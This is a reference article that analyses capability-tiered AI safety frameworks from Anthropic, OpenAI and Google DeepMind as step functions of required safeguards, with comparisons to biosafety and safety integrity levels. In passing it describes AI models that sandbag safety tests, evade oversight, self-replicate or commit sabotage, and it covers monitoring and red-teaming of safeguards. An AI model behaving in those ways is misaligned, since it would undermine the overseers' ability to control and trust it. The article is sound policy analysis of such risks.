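# Capability-tiered AI safety frameworks as step-function models of required safeguards

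## What capability-tiered safety frameworks are and where they came from

A capability-tiered safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer ties a model's safeguards to what the model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. The developer describes in advance a level of ability it considers dangerous, called a capability threshold, and commits to stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. An example is being able to coach an amateur through making a biological weapon. A tier is the range of ability between one threshold and the next, together with the safeguards that apply in that range.

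The frameworks cover frontier models, which RAND (2024), a US research organisation, defines as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of their time. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve their frameworks for very large harms. Anthropic (2023) set the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage in the first version of its policy, and the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses almost the same figures.

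The tiers are based on "if-then commitments." If a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place before training it further or releasing it, and must wait if Y isn't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains these commitments in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

### One commitment, from threshold to safeguard

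Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make these weapons, and even fewer would want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would make that expertise available to anyone with access to the model.

The developer first writes down the threshold. In Karnofsky's example, the attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no specialist experience. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

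Next comes the test. A capability evaluation is a test of whether a model has some particular ability, and here the ideal one is obviously out of the question, since it would involve people making and releasing weapons. Karnofsky describes some substitutes:

- Volunteers could attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps, using a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. This is slow and expensive.
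- A human expert could play the part of a future model, advising one group of volunteers over Slack while a control group works without help. That reveals nothing directly about any existing model, but the transcripts would show where advice matters most, and researchers could turn them into quick automated tests.
- Evaluators could simply quiz the model on biology and chemistry. In 2024 most evaluations looked like this.

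Because the quiz is much easier than the real task, a model that does badly on it is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but a model that does well may or may not make one. Developers can therefore leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that a model is close to the threshold, rather than waiting for proof that it has passed it. A model may also look weaker than it is because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or stronger than it is because it memorised similar questions in training.

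If the test triggers the commitment, the developer needs two kinds of safeguards. Deployment safeguards protect against people misusing a model in use and against the model itself acting harmfully. For example, the developer may train the model to refuse dangerous requests or run a second model to watch for them. A "red team" of specialists tests these safeguards by trying to extract the dangerous help anyway, and the safeguards pass only if the team fails.

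Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities. Anyone who holds the weights can easily train away the model's refusals, so even a model that no user could trick would be dangerous if stolen. In Karnofsky's version of the commitment, a developer that can't provide both kinds of safeguard should neither deploy such a model nor store it. In practice, that probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

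### Why make the safeguards conditional?

The main attraction of if-then commitments is lower cost. Strong security and reliable misuse prevention are expensive, and most models don't need them. Under an if-then commitment, the developer pays for them only when a model is close to having dangerous capabilities, and handles models below the threshold as before.

This also lets people who disagree about AI risk support the same policy. Someone who expects dangerous models next year should expect the policy to require serious safeguards soon, while someone who thinks the worry is overblown should expect it to require little more than running some tests. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) makes the same argument, on the condition that "the evaluations are sufficiently accurate". METR added that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warnings without constant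 false alarms. If the tests are poor, so is the compromise, because a developer could cross the threshold while everyone believed the policy was working.

Companies have to spend some of the money before a dangerous ability appears, though, because evaluations are needed from the start and safeguards take time to build. Anthropic reported that its security, trust and safety, red-teaming and interpretability teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next tier. Karnofsky counts this as a benefit, because a company that has made the commitment and expects the dangerous ability in a certain number of years knows what it has to finish by then. That seems right, but the company may be spending money on a danger that never arrives.

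He also acknowledges that if-then commitments suit a small number of discrete, preventable catastrophes but are poorly suited to harm that builds up through many smaller incidents. He doesn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he thinks the scheme will eventually need regulation and probably international coordination. In the meantime, he allows for an "escape clause", under which a developer may drop its commitments if a competitor that has made none is close to building a more capable model.

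### From one proposal to twelve policies

METR, then called ARC Evals, published its proposal on 26 September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". It asked developers to decide which abilities would make further scaling unsafe, which protections they would need, how they would catch early warning signs, whether they were prepared to pause, and how outsiders could verify all of this. Besides bioweapons, METR examined the example of a model that can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles without human help. For the most dangerous models, such as one that could cause human extinction, it suggested that a developer might commit to pausing indefinitely, because adequate protection might require advances in basic science.

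The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic credited ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano for the underlying design, and later described itself as the first major AI company to publish such a policy. The policy's tiers were called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a name Anthropic borrowed loosely from the US biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens and used until it rewrote the policy in 2026. ASL-1 covered models that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2, where Anthropic placed its own model of the time, Claude 2, covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are too unreliable to matter in practice. ASL-3 covered models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to specify its abilities and warning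 signs before training an ASL-3 model.

The policy separated two sources of danger, misuse and misalignment, and most later frameworks make the same distinction. Misuse is deliberate harm by a person, as when a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon. In misalignment, nobody intends harm, but the model itself acts against its designers' intentions. Deployment safeguards can address either, but preventing misuse requires stopping the model from following the wrong people's instructions, while addressing misalignment requires dealing with a model that may not be following anyone's.

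OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a 27-page document that Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) described as a matrix. It covered four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI would grade each model in each category as low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards and once after. It would release only models graded medium or below after safeguards, and further develop only those graded high or below after safeguards. It would base its protection of a model's weights on the grade before safeguards.

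Anthropic sorted models by their underlying knowledge and ability. It ignored their safety training, reasoning that a thief could remove it for less than 1 percent of what the model had cost to train. OpenAI's release rule applied to the risk that remained with safeguards in place, so a model with dangerous knowledge could qualify for release if the safeguards brought its grade down to medium.

Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), are capability levels at which a model without safeguards could enable severe harm. The first version listed the levels and possible safeguards but, as the Carnegie Endowment essay points out, did not specify which safeguards applied at each level. Google DeepMind would decide case by case, and said it intended to match safeguards to levels later.

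In the same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. They promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve policies published as of December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

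METR checked these for nine elements, and they turn out to be less alike than the shared vocabulary implies:

| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
| --- | --- |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Stated timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
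| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing designed to bring out a model's full ability | 7 |

METR found no capability thresholds in the policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, so only nine of the twelve policies are strictly capability-tiered frameworks. Amazon and xAI have thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, but no conditions for halting development. The policies most often cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

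### The RAND Security Levels

For the "then" half of the commitment, the most developed piece of shared equipment is a scale for the security of model weights, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind both drew on. RAND built it from the published literature and interviews with about thirty experts in security and AI. The case for concentrating on weights is partly economic. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, whereas someone who already had the weights of such a model could run it for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, including stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins, and graded security by the strongest attacker that a system could be expected to withstand:

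| Level | Attacker | Independent layers of security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | None specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
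| SL5 | The handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also needs everything in SL1 and SL2. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but increasingly disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible". The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, now in its first revision, is a later attempt to turn that level into requirements for data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five-level scheme to the know-how behind models, which is harder to protect because some of it can leak in a brief conversation.

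RAND describes its categories of attacker as "thresholds along a continuum of capabilities, not step changes between completely distinct groups". Companies and policymakers needed dividing lines to be able to discuss that continuum, and RAND drew them in reasonable places.

The same may be true of the capability thresholds in the frameworks, where it would matter more because crossing one is supposed to trigger so much. The first question for the rest of this reference is therefore whether the thresholds lie at real breakpoints, meaning levels of ability at which the danger or the safety method needed changes. The second is whether the safeguards above each threshold are written down. Many initially weren't. Anthropic had only promised to write them for ASL-4, and Google DeepMind listed levels and safeguards without specifying which safeguards went with which level.

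## Required safeguards as a step function of capability

The right place for a threshold depends on how the need for safeguards grows as models improve. Developers don't write their policies as equations, so the notation used here is a simplified interpretation of their frameworks.

Let c be a model's capability, and suppose for now that a single number captures it. R(c) is the strength of safeguards that a model of capability c needs for its risk to be acceptable, and S(c) is the strength that the framework requires. The framework sets capability thresholds t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, and requires the same strength, sₖ, for every model between tₖ and tₖ₊₁. S(c) is therefore a step function, flat within each tier with a jump at each threshold. The framework is adequate only if S(c) ≥ R(c) at every level of capability a model might have.

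If R rises smoothly within a tier, the model just below the next threshold needs the most protection, so sₖ must be at least R(tₖ₊₁). If the developer instead sets sₖ = R(tₖ), the safeguards are strong enough for a model at the bottom of the tier but too weak for every more capable model in it.

A tier's safeguards have to work for every model between its threshold and the next one. Developers can easily make the mistake of designing them only for the first model that would be dangerous, because they define the tier by describing that model.

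Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of the policy, has an example of designing for the top of a tier. A model enters the tier when it can significantly help people with an undergraduate-level science background to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The next CBRN threshold is substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. In between, the ASL-3 security standard covers theft by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and states using broad, untargeted techniques. It leaves out states that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten other groups with state-level resources, on the grounds that further testing should show that the model wouldn't meaningfully help them do harm. That reasoning holds only while the model stays well below the next threshold, so Anthropic paired the upgrade to ASL-3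 with a follow-up test of exactly that. (A state might still steal a model for some purpose that the thresholds don't cover.)

Anthropic also left a margin for improvements after testing, since a thief or a customer could fine-tune the model months later. The safeguards therefore have to cover R(c + d), where d is the later gain in capability. Anthropic called these effects "very difficult" to estimate.

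### Does the need jump, or do the tiers round it up?

Two quite different beliefs about R lead to the same staircase of a policy.

On the "jump reading", R is itself close to a step function. It stays flat for long stretches, then rises sharply when a safety method stops working or a new kind of harm becomes possible. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious damage even if it tried. At some level of capability, that argument no longer holds and the developer needs a different one. The thresholds belong at these breakpoints, and if they are there, a framework can have very few tiers without requiring unnecessary safeguards.

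On the rounding reading, the required safeguards, R, rise smoothly with capability. Tiers exist because a company can't redesign its safeguards for every small improvement, so it rounds up, as a post office charges one price for every letter up to a set weight. No placement of the thresholds is uniquely correct, though some are more convenient than others. RAND takes this view of its attacker categories.

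Anthropic's wording fits either reading. In its 2025 policy, reaching a threshold signals "a meaningful increase in the level of risk" if the safeguards stay the same. That increase could happen suddenly at the threshold or build up gradually from the previous one. Anthropic also wanted safeguards to be "proportional to the nature and extent" of a model's risks. That sounds more like rounding a gradual increase into steps, since strictly proportional safeguards would rise continuously with risk.

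Some experiments could tell the two apart:

- Researchers could measure the danger from a series of models, for instance by how much each one helps novices with laboratory tasks. If R jumps, the results should barely change inside a tier and then climb steeply near a threshold. If R is smooth, they should climb throughout.
- They could keep one safeguard fixed and try it on stronger and stronger models. A monitor that catches nearly all bad behaviour up to some point and very little beyond it is evidence of a jump. If its catch rate slips a few points with each model, that is evidence of a slope.
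- They could compare two models from the same tier, one near the bottom and one near the top. If R is flat there, the same safeguards should protect both about equally well.

The choice of scale for c can mislead, because the same data may look gentle when plotted against training compute and steep when plotted against a test score. Stretching the axis can't create a real gap in a smooth curve, but developers see only a limited number of models. If the danger goes from low to high between one model and its successor, nobody can tell whether it jumped or rose very fast.

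That distinction may not matter much in practice, because the developer needs the new safeguards before the successor arrives either way. Whether R is flat within the tiers matters more, because it determines whether safeguards designed for a tier's entry point will remain sufficient throughout that tier. R may also jump for one kind of danger and rise gradually for another.

### What wide tiers cost

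If R is smooth, adding tiers reduces wasted protection but increases administrative work. In the simplest case, R(c) = c, models are spread evenly over capabilities from 0 to 12, and each tier provides exactly the protection needed at its top. A model at the bottom of a tier of width w then has w units more protection than it needs. This excess falls linearly to zero at the top of the tier, so it averages w/2.

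| Tier width | Number of tiers | Strength required in each | Average excess | Largest excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3 | 4, 8, 12 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 12 | 1, 2, 3, and so on up to 12 | 0.5 | 1 |

A developer could reduce the wide tiers' average excess to zero by setting each tier's safeguards for its midpoint, but half of all models would then have too little protection. The condition therefore has to hold at every c, not just on average.

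Narrow tiers require less excess protection, but each tier needs its own tests, safeguards and audits. If each tier costs F to run, and each unit of excess protection costs a per unit of capability it covers, then tiers of width w cost 12F/w + 6aw in total over the 12-unit range. This total is lowest when w = √(2F/a), so the best width is 4 if F is 8a and 1 if F is a/2. A framework with few tiers can therefore make sense even if nothing changes abruptly at its thresholds.

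The picture changes if R doubles with each unit of capability, so that R(c) = 2ᶜ. In a tier 4 wide, a model at the top needs 2⁴ = 16 times as much protection as a model at the bottom:

| Tier | Needed at the bottom | Needed at the top |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | 1 | 16 |
| 4 to 8 | 16 | 256 |
| 8 to 12 | 256 | 4,096 |

Safeguards designed for models at the tier's entry point would provide about one sixteenth of the protection that its strongest models require. Safeguards designed for the strongest models are safe but expensive, at roughly three times the tier's average requirement. The mismatch is much smaller in tiers of width 1, where models at the top require only twice as much protection as those at the bottom.

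"Sixteen times as strong" needs a definition, which could be that a sixteenth as many attacks get through. The numbers are invented to illustrate how much depends on the shape of R, and they are not evidence of what that shape is.

Wide tiers also raise the stakes of each test. In the doubling example, a model that crosses from the first tier into the second requires 256 units of protection, up from 16. When a model is close to the boundary, the tier evaluators assign it therefore matters a great deal to its developer.

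### The last tier

Every tier except the last has an upper limit that the developer can design for. If R keeps growing, any fixed list of safeguards for the last tier will eventually be insufficient for some AI system. This is an inference from the step-function model, and it fails if R levels off. But a developer who doesn't know that R levels off has to plan for the possibility that it doesn't, and there are three obvious options.

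A ceiling is a commitment never to build a model beyond a certain capability. METR's suggestion of an indefinite pause for models that could cause human extinction comes close to this.

Another is a halt rule, under which development stops whenever the safeguards aren't sufficient, however capable the model is. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a version of this for ASL-3. If Anthropic couldn't meet the standard at once, it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place and it had "established it is sufficient for the model". That last condition makes the rule useful in a last tier, because completing the listed safeguards isn't enough to meet it. Anthropic expected to need the stronger restrictions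 only rarely.

The third option is to promise further tiers, and Anthropic did this too. While upgrading a model's safeguards, it would add any thresholds for which those safeguards "would be insufficient", and it would describe the safeguards for a new threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. For its highest threshold in AI research, the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress, it required at least ASL-4 security and expected to need something stronger. So the top step of the staircase had a minimum height and no stated maximum. (Anthropic still hadn't written the ASL-4 standard.)

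A developer can keep a promise of this kind only if it has enough time to build the safeguards. If capability rises by g units a year and new safeguards take T years to design and build, work has to start by the time c is gT below the threshold. For example, if each tier is 4 units wide, capability rises by 4 units a year and the safeguards take eighteen months, work has to start 6 units below the threshold. The developer would then have to start on one tier's safeguards before its models had entered the tier below.

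A developer can also avoid the problem by requiring a result instead of a list of safeguards. Anthropic did this for its lower AI research threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Besides ASL-3 security, it required a written case that identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. Such a requirement gets harder to meet as models get more dangerous, so it isn't a step function. The difficulty is then in judging whether the evidence is good enough.

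### More than one kind of capability

A model's capability varies by domain. It can be excellent at chemistry and very poor at working on its own for a week, and the two abilities create different dangers, so frameworks set separate thresholds for each domain. The required safeguards also differ. At Anthropic's lower CBRN threshold, the model needed to meet the ASL-3 standards for both deployment and security. At the lower AI research threshold, it needed the security standard and the written case, but not the deployment standard.

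Separate thresholds can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose the thresholds for biology and autonomous work are both 4, but danger begins when the two scores add up to 6. A model that scores 3.5 on each stays below both thresholds even though its total is 7. Anthropic partly addressed this by requiring, as part of its full capability assessment, a compelling case that its tests covered every substantial threat. It also tested whether models could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks, as an early sign of several abilities at once, including AI research and autonomous replication.

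R also depends on the outside world. Anthropic attached firm safeguards to its CBRN thresholds partly because it saw "no clear reason" to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. It set no threshold for cyberattacks in that policy, partly because it thought that by the time models were very good at hacking, the same abilities might be helping defenders enough to make stronger safeguards unnecessary. If that happened, R would fall while c stayed the same, and a fixed threshold would be too strict. A fixed threshold could also become too lax if attackers got better tools from elsewhere.

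### Biosafety levels

AI Safety Levels are named after biosafety levels, which classify laboratory work from 1 to 4. The US manual that sets them out, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, bases them on four main criteria: how infectious an agent is, how severe a disease it causes, how easily it spreads, and what kind of work the laboratory is doing.

Each biosafety level has its own practices, equipment and facilities. *Summary of Recommended Biosafety Levels for Infectious Agents*, a chart in the manual's fifth edition, shows how the levels build on one another. Level 1, for agents that don't consistently cause disease in healthy adults, requires standard laboratory practice, a bench and a sink. Level 2, for agents that cause human disease through cuts, swallowing or contact with the eyes and mouth, adds limited access, warning signs, precautions with needles and other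 sharp objects, and a biosafety manual.

Some of these boundaries seem to mark real jumps in the required safeguards, with a physical cause. Handling needles more carefully does not protect people from an agent they catch by breathing, so the laboratory has to control the air as well, which takes different methods.

The biosafety levels differ from the AI frameworks in two large ways. First, microbiologists had been working with dangerous agents, and catching diseases from them, for decades before the manual first appeared in 1984, so it could base all four levels, including the top one, on existing practice. Developers have no comparable experience with models far beyond the current ones. Second, the top level is less of a problem because a virus doesn't look for weaknesses in the building. Once a laboratory has isolated its staff and its air from the most dangerous agents known, it is at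 least plausible that R stops rising. It's much less clear that R levels off for AI models.

Even so, biosafety experts have become wary of reading too much into the numbers. The sixth edition of CDC's manual is advisory and its core principle is risk assessment, because no single document can list every combination of risks and precautions. WHO (2021) went further in the fourth edition of its own laboratory manual. According to ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, the material on levels 2 and 3 is now under "heightened control measures", and level 4 has become "maximum containment measures". The old numbers had led people to think that the agent alone determined the right kind of laboratory, when the procedure and the competence of the staff matter too. People could make a similar mistake with capability tiers if they treat c as the only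 thing that determines R.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers use a more openly artificial set of tiers for electronic safety systems, such as the device that stops a train if the driver collapses. The international standard IEC 61508 gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, according to how rarely it is allowed to fail. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, traces the idea partly to a change of mind among engineers, who had stopped thinking of systems as simply safe or unsafe and accepted that risk is a continuum. The levels cut that continuum into tenfold bands:

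| Level | In continuous use: chance of a dangerous failure per hour | In rare use: chance of failing when needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

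This is a pure case of the rounding reading. In *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, Ladkin (2008) sees a few broad bands as attractive because engineers only have to estimate the general region of a function's reliability, not its exact value. On the scale of the doubling example, each band is about 3.3 units wide.

Engineers also have an advantage over AI developers. They work out R, the amount of risk a function has to remove, and then look up the band. Because the bands divide R itself, the rounding error within a band is at most tenfold. AI frameworks divide capability, c, so developers have to guess how R changes between thresholds.

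The trouble starts when the standard recommends particular software development techniques for each band, with more rigour at higher levels. Redmill calls these assignments value judgements. Ladkin objects that nobody has shown a link between a specific technique and a specific failure rate, and that even if someone did, there would be no reason to expect the boundary to fall at a power of ten. He would rather let engineers choose their own techniques and make them demonstrate the result.

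His proposal has a problem, though. Work published in 1993 had already shown that statistical testing can't feasibly confirm that software fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, which is the threshold for SIL 1. For software in continuous use, the levels therefore mostly prescribe effort that engineers hope will produce the required reliability.

The scale also has gaps at both ends. A function that is allowed to fail once in 10,000 hours falls below SIL 1, so the standard gives no guidance for it, although it may be just as critical to safety as any other. At the top, the standard doesn't let anyone claim fewer than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. This caps the last tier by limiting what engineers may claim, even though a system may need to be safer than that. Ladkin gives the example of a car component that accumulates around 10 billion hours of use over its lifetime.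 Even at the best failure rate the standard recognises, it would fail dangerously about ten times.

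## How the frameworks define their capability thresholds

AI developers define their capability thresholds mostly in words, such as "significantly help" or "many hardened real-world critical systems", and someone has to decide what those words mean for a particular model. Engineers, by contrast, can define a safety integrity level with numbers.

Three documents define the current thresholds. Anthropic's are in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and presents them as part of a set of recommendations for the whole industry. OpenAI's are in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still using the old ratings in November, when it classed a new model as Critical, according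 to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Google DeepMind's are in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released on 17 April.

### The thresholds by domain

In the table, "uplift" means how much a model raises someone's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available tools. A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw that its makers don't yet know about. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds than its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs).

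| Domain | Threshold | A model reaches it when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic: non-novel weapons | it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe |
| | Anthropic: novel weapons | it can replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to design and use a new weapon |
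| | OpenAI: High | it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats |
| | OpenAI: Critical | it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to laboratory equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat by itself |
| | Google: CBRN TCL | it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm |
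| | Google: CBRN CCL | it gives the same attackers enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI: High | it removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| | OpenAI: Critical | it develops zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems by itself, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
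| | Google: Cyber CCL | it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | Anthropic: automated R&D | it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
| | OpenAI: High | it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 |
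| | OpenAI: Critical | it is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months |
| | Google: acceleration CCL | its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| | Google: automation CCL | it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
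| Misalignment | Anthropic: high-stakes settings | people rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| | Google: stealth and situational awareness TCL | it understands its situation and evades oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a significant loss of human control |
| Manipulation | Google: CCL (exploratory) | it can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm at severe scale |

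*CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of threat models from Anthropic's policy, uses the label CB-1 for the non-novel weapons threshold.

The thresholds have some large gaps. Anthropic still has none for cyberattacks, and only Google has one for manipulation. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it handles persuasion outside the framework, and Anthropic decided in 2025 that it didn't understand the danger well enough to make commitments about it. Google's CBRN thresholds include nuclear and radiological weapons, which Anthropic covered in 2025 but leaves out of its current thresholds.

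OpenAI has published its criteria for choosing domains, which it based partly on Meta's framework. A capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm. The harm must be impossible to cause in the same way with existing tools (those of 2021, for example), and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Because of the measurability condition, OpenAI may set no threshold for a danger even if it considers that danger serious. It keeps a separate list of "Research Categories", which includes a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, and "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on safety tests. Some of these are on the list because OpenAI can't yet measure them rigorously. Others do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other dangers.

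### Why Google added a lower kind of threshold

CCLs concern severe harm, so they leave out models that could do a lot of damage on a smaller scale. Google introduced TCLs to "capture significant risks that may manifest at a lower capability threshold", and manages those risks with a proportionately lighter process. In the step-function model, TCLs add a low step before the first high one.

There are two TCLs so far. The CBRN TCL involves the same attackers as the CBRN CCL and differs only in the amount of harm. Google doesn't quantify "significant" or "severe", so evaluators have to judge the boundary between them.

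The stealth and situational awareness TCL is about what the model might do by itself. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the threshold if Google "cannot rule out" that these abilities would let it significantly undermine human control. This wording puts the burden of proof on Google. If its tests are poor, it can't rule much out, and the model should count as having reached the threshold. When a developer instead words a threshold as "the model can do X", poor tests may fail to find X, and the model would then count as below the threshold.

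Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly before its CCLs, because a fast-improving model could reach a CCL between two rounds of testing. Google can move an alert threshold if a model triggers it while still far from the CCL. A TCL instead marks a danger that matters even if the model never improves further.

### Anthropic's earlier AI research levels

Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic judged its models against version 2.2 of its policy, which had two thresholds for AI research:

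- AI R&D-4 was the ability to take over completely the job of a junior researcher who works remotely for Anthropic.
- AI R&D-5 was the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms.

That version had two weapons thresholds, CBRN-3 for people with basic technical training and CBRN-4 for state programmes. The threshold numbers don't always match the AI Safety Levels. For example, AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security.

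The current policy has no AI research threshold as low as AI R&D-4. Its automated R&D threshold is closer to AI R&D-5, although Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework described AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of progress.

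The policy now includes a worked example. In a normal year, developers use 3 times as much computing power and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for an effective scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the researchers' productivity might achieve less, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

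Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

### What a tester would have to measure

Most thresholds describe whom a model helps, whose work it can do, how fast AI is progressing, or how much harm would follow. Some combine these criteria, and each criterion requires a different kind of test.

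One way to test a threshold defined by whom a model helps is to run a trial with volunteers, like those Karnofsky describes. Novices are easy to find, because plenty of people have an undergraduate science degree, which is Anthropic's example of a basic technical background. Trials with more skilled people are harder, because experts are scarce and can already do much of the task, which makes the model's contribution harder to see. A company can't run such a trial for CBRN-4, which concerned state weapons programmes.

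The choice of baseline is also a problem. OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 for novel weapons and states no baseline for non-novel ones. An old baseline is useful because if developers compared each model with the one before it, every model might add only a little, and they could go from harmless to very dangerous models without crossing a threshold. But evaluators can't give a control group the internet of 2021, so they have to approximate it, for example by banning AI tools.

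Thresholds about replacing workers are easier to test in some ways, because an AI company has plenty of real research tasks and staff to compare the model with, and the tests don't require handling pathogens. But "fully" automating a job includes doing things that are hard to test, such as noticing that a result looks wrong. A model that can do 95 percent of a researcher's tasks hasn't fully automated the job, and the test may leave out the remaining 5 percent. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

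Costs are easier to check. Anthropic counts a model as a competitive replacement if its costs are within a factor of five of the staff's, while Google requires the two costs to be about equal. A model that did the work at four times the cost would meet Anthropic's cost condition but not Google's.

When a threshold is based on the speed of progress, the developer can measure how fast its models are improving instead of designing a test, but it detects the change late. Google's acceleration CCL applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up AI development, so the model is already in use when it qualifies. OpenAI calls its own measure of speed a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with a leading indicator, a superhuman research agent. Anthropic also counts an expected doubling in the pace of progress, which gives an earlier warning but relies on a forecast rather than a measurement.

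The developer then has to work out why progress sped up, since buying more chips or hiring more people could also have caused it. For Anthropic, it is enough that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

Google expects acceleration to come from systems of models integrated with workflows, so in the step-function model, c would describe the whole research operation rather than a single model. Anthropic's misalignment threshold is even further from a simple scale of capability, because it also depends on how much people rely on a system and what the system can access. A company could cross it by giving an existing model much wider access to the company's internal systems, without any new training.

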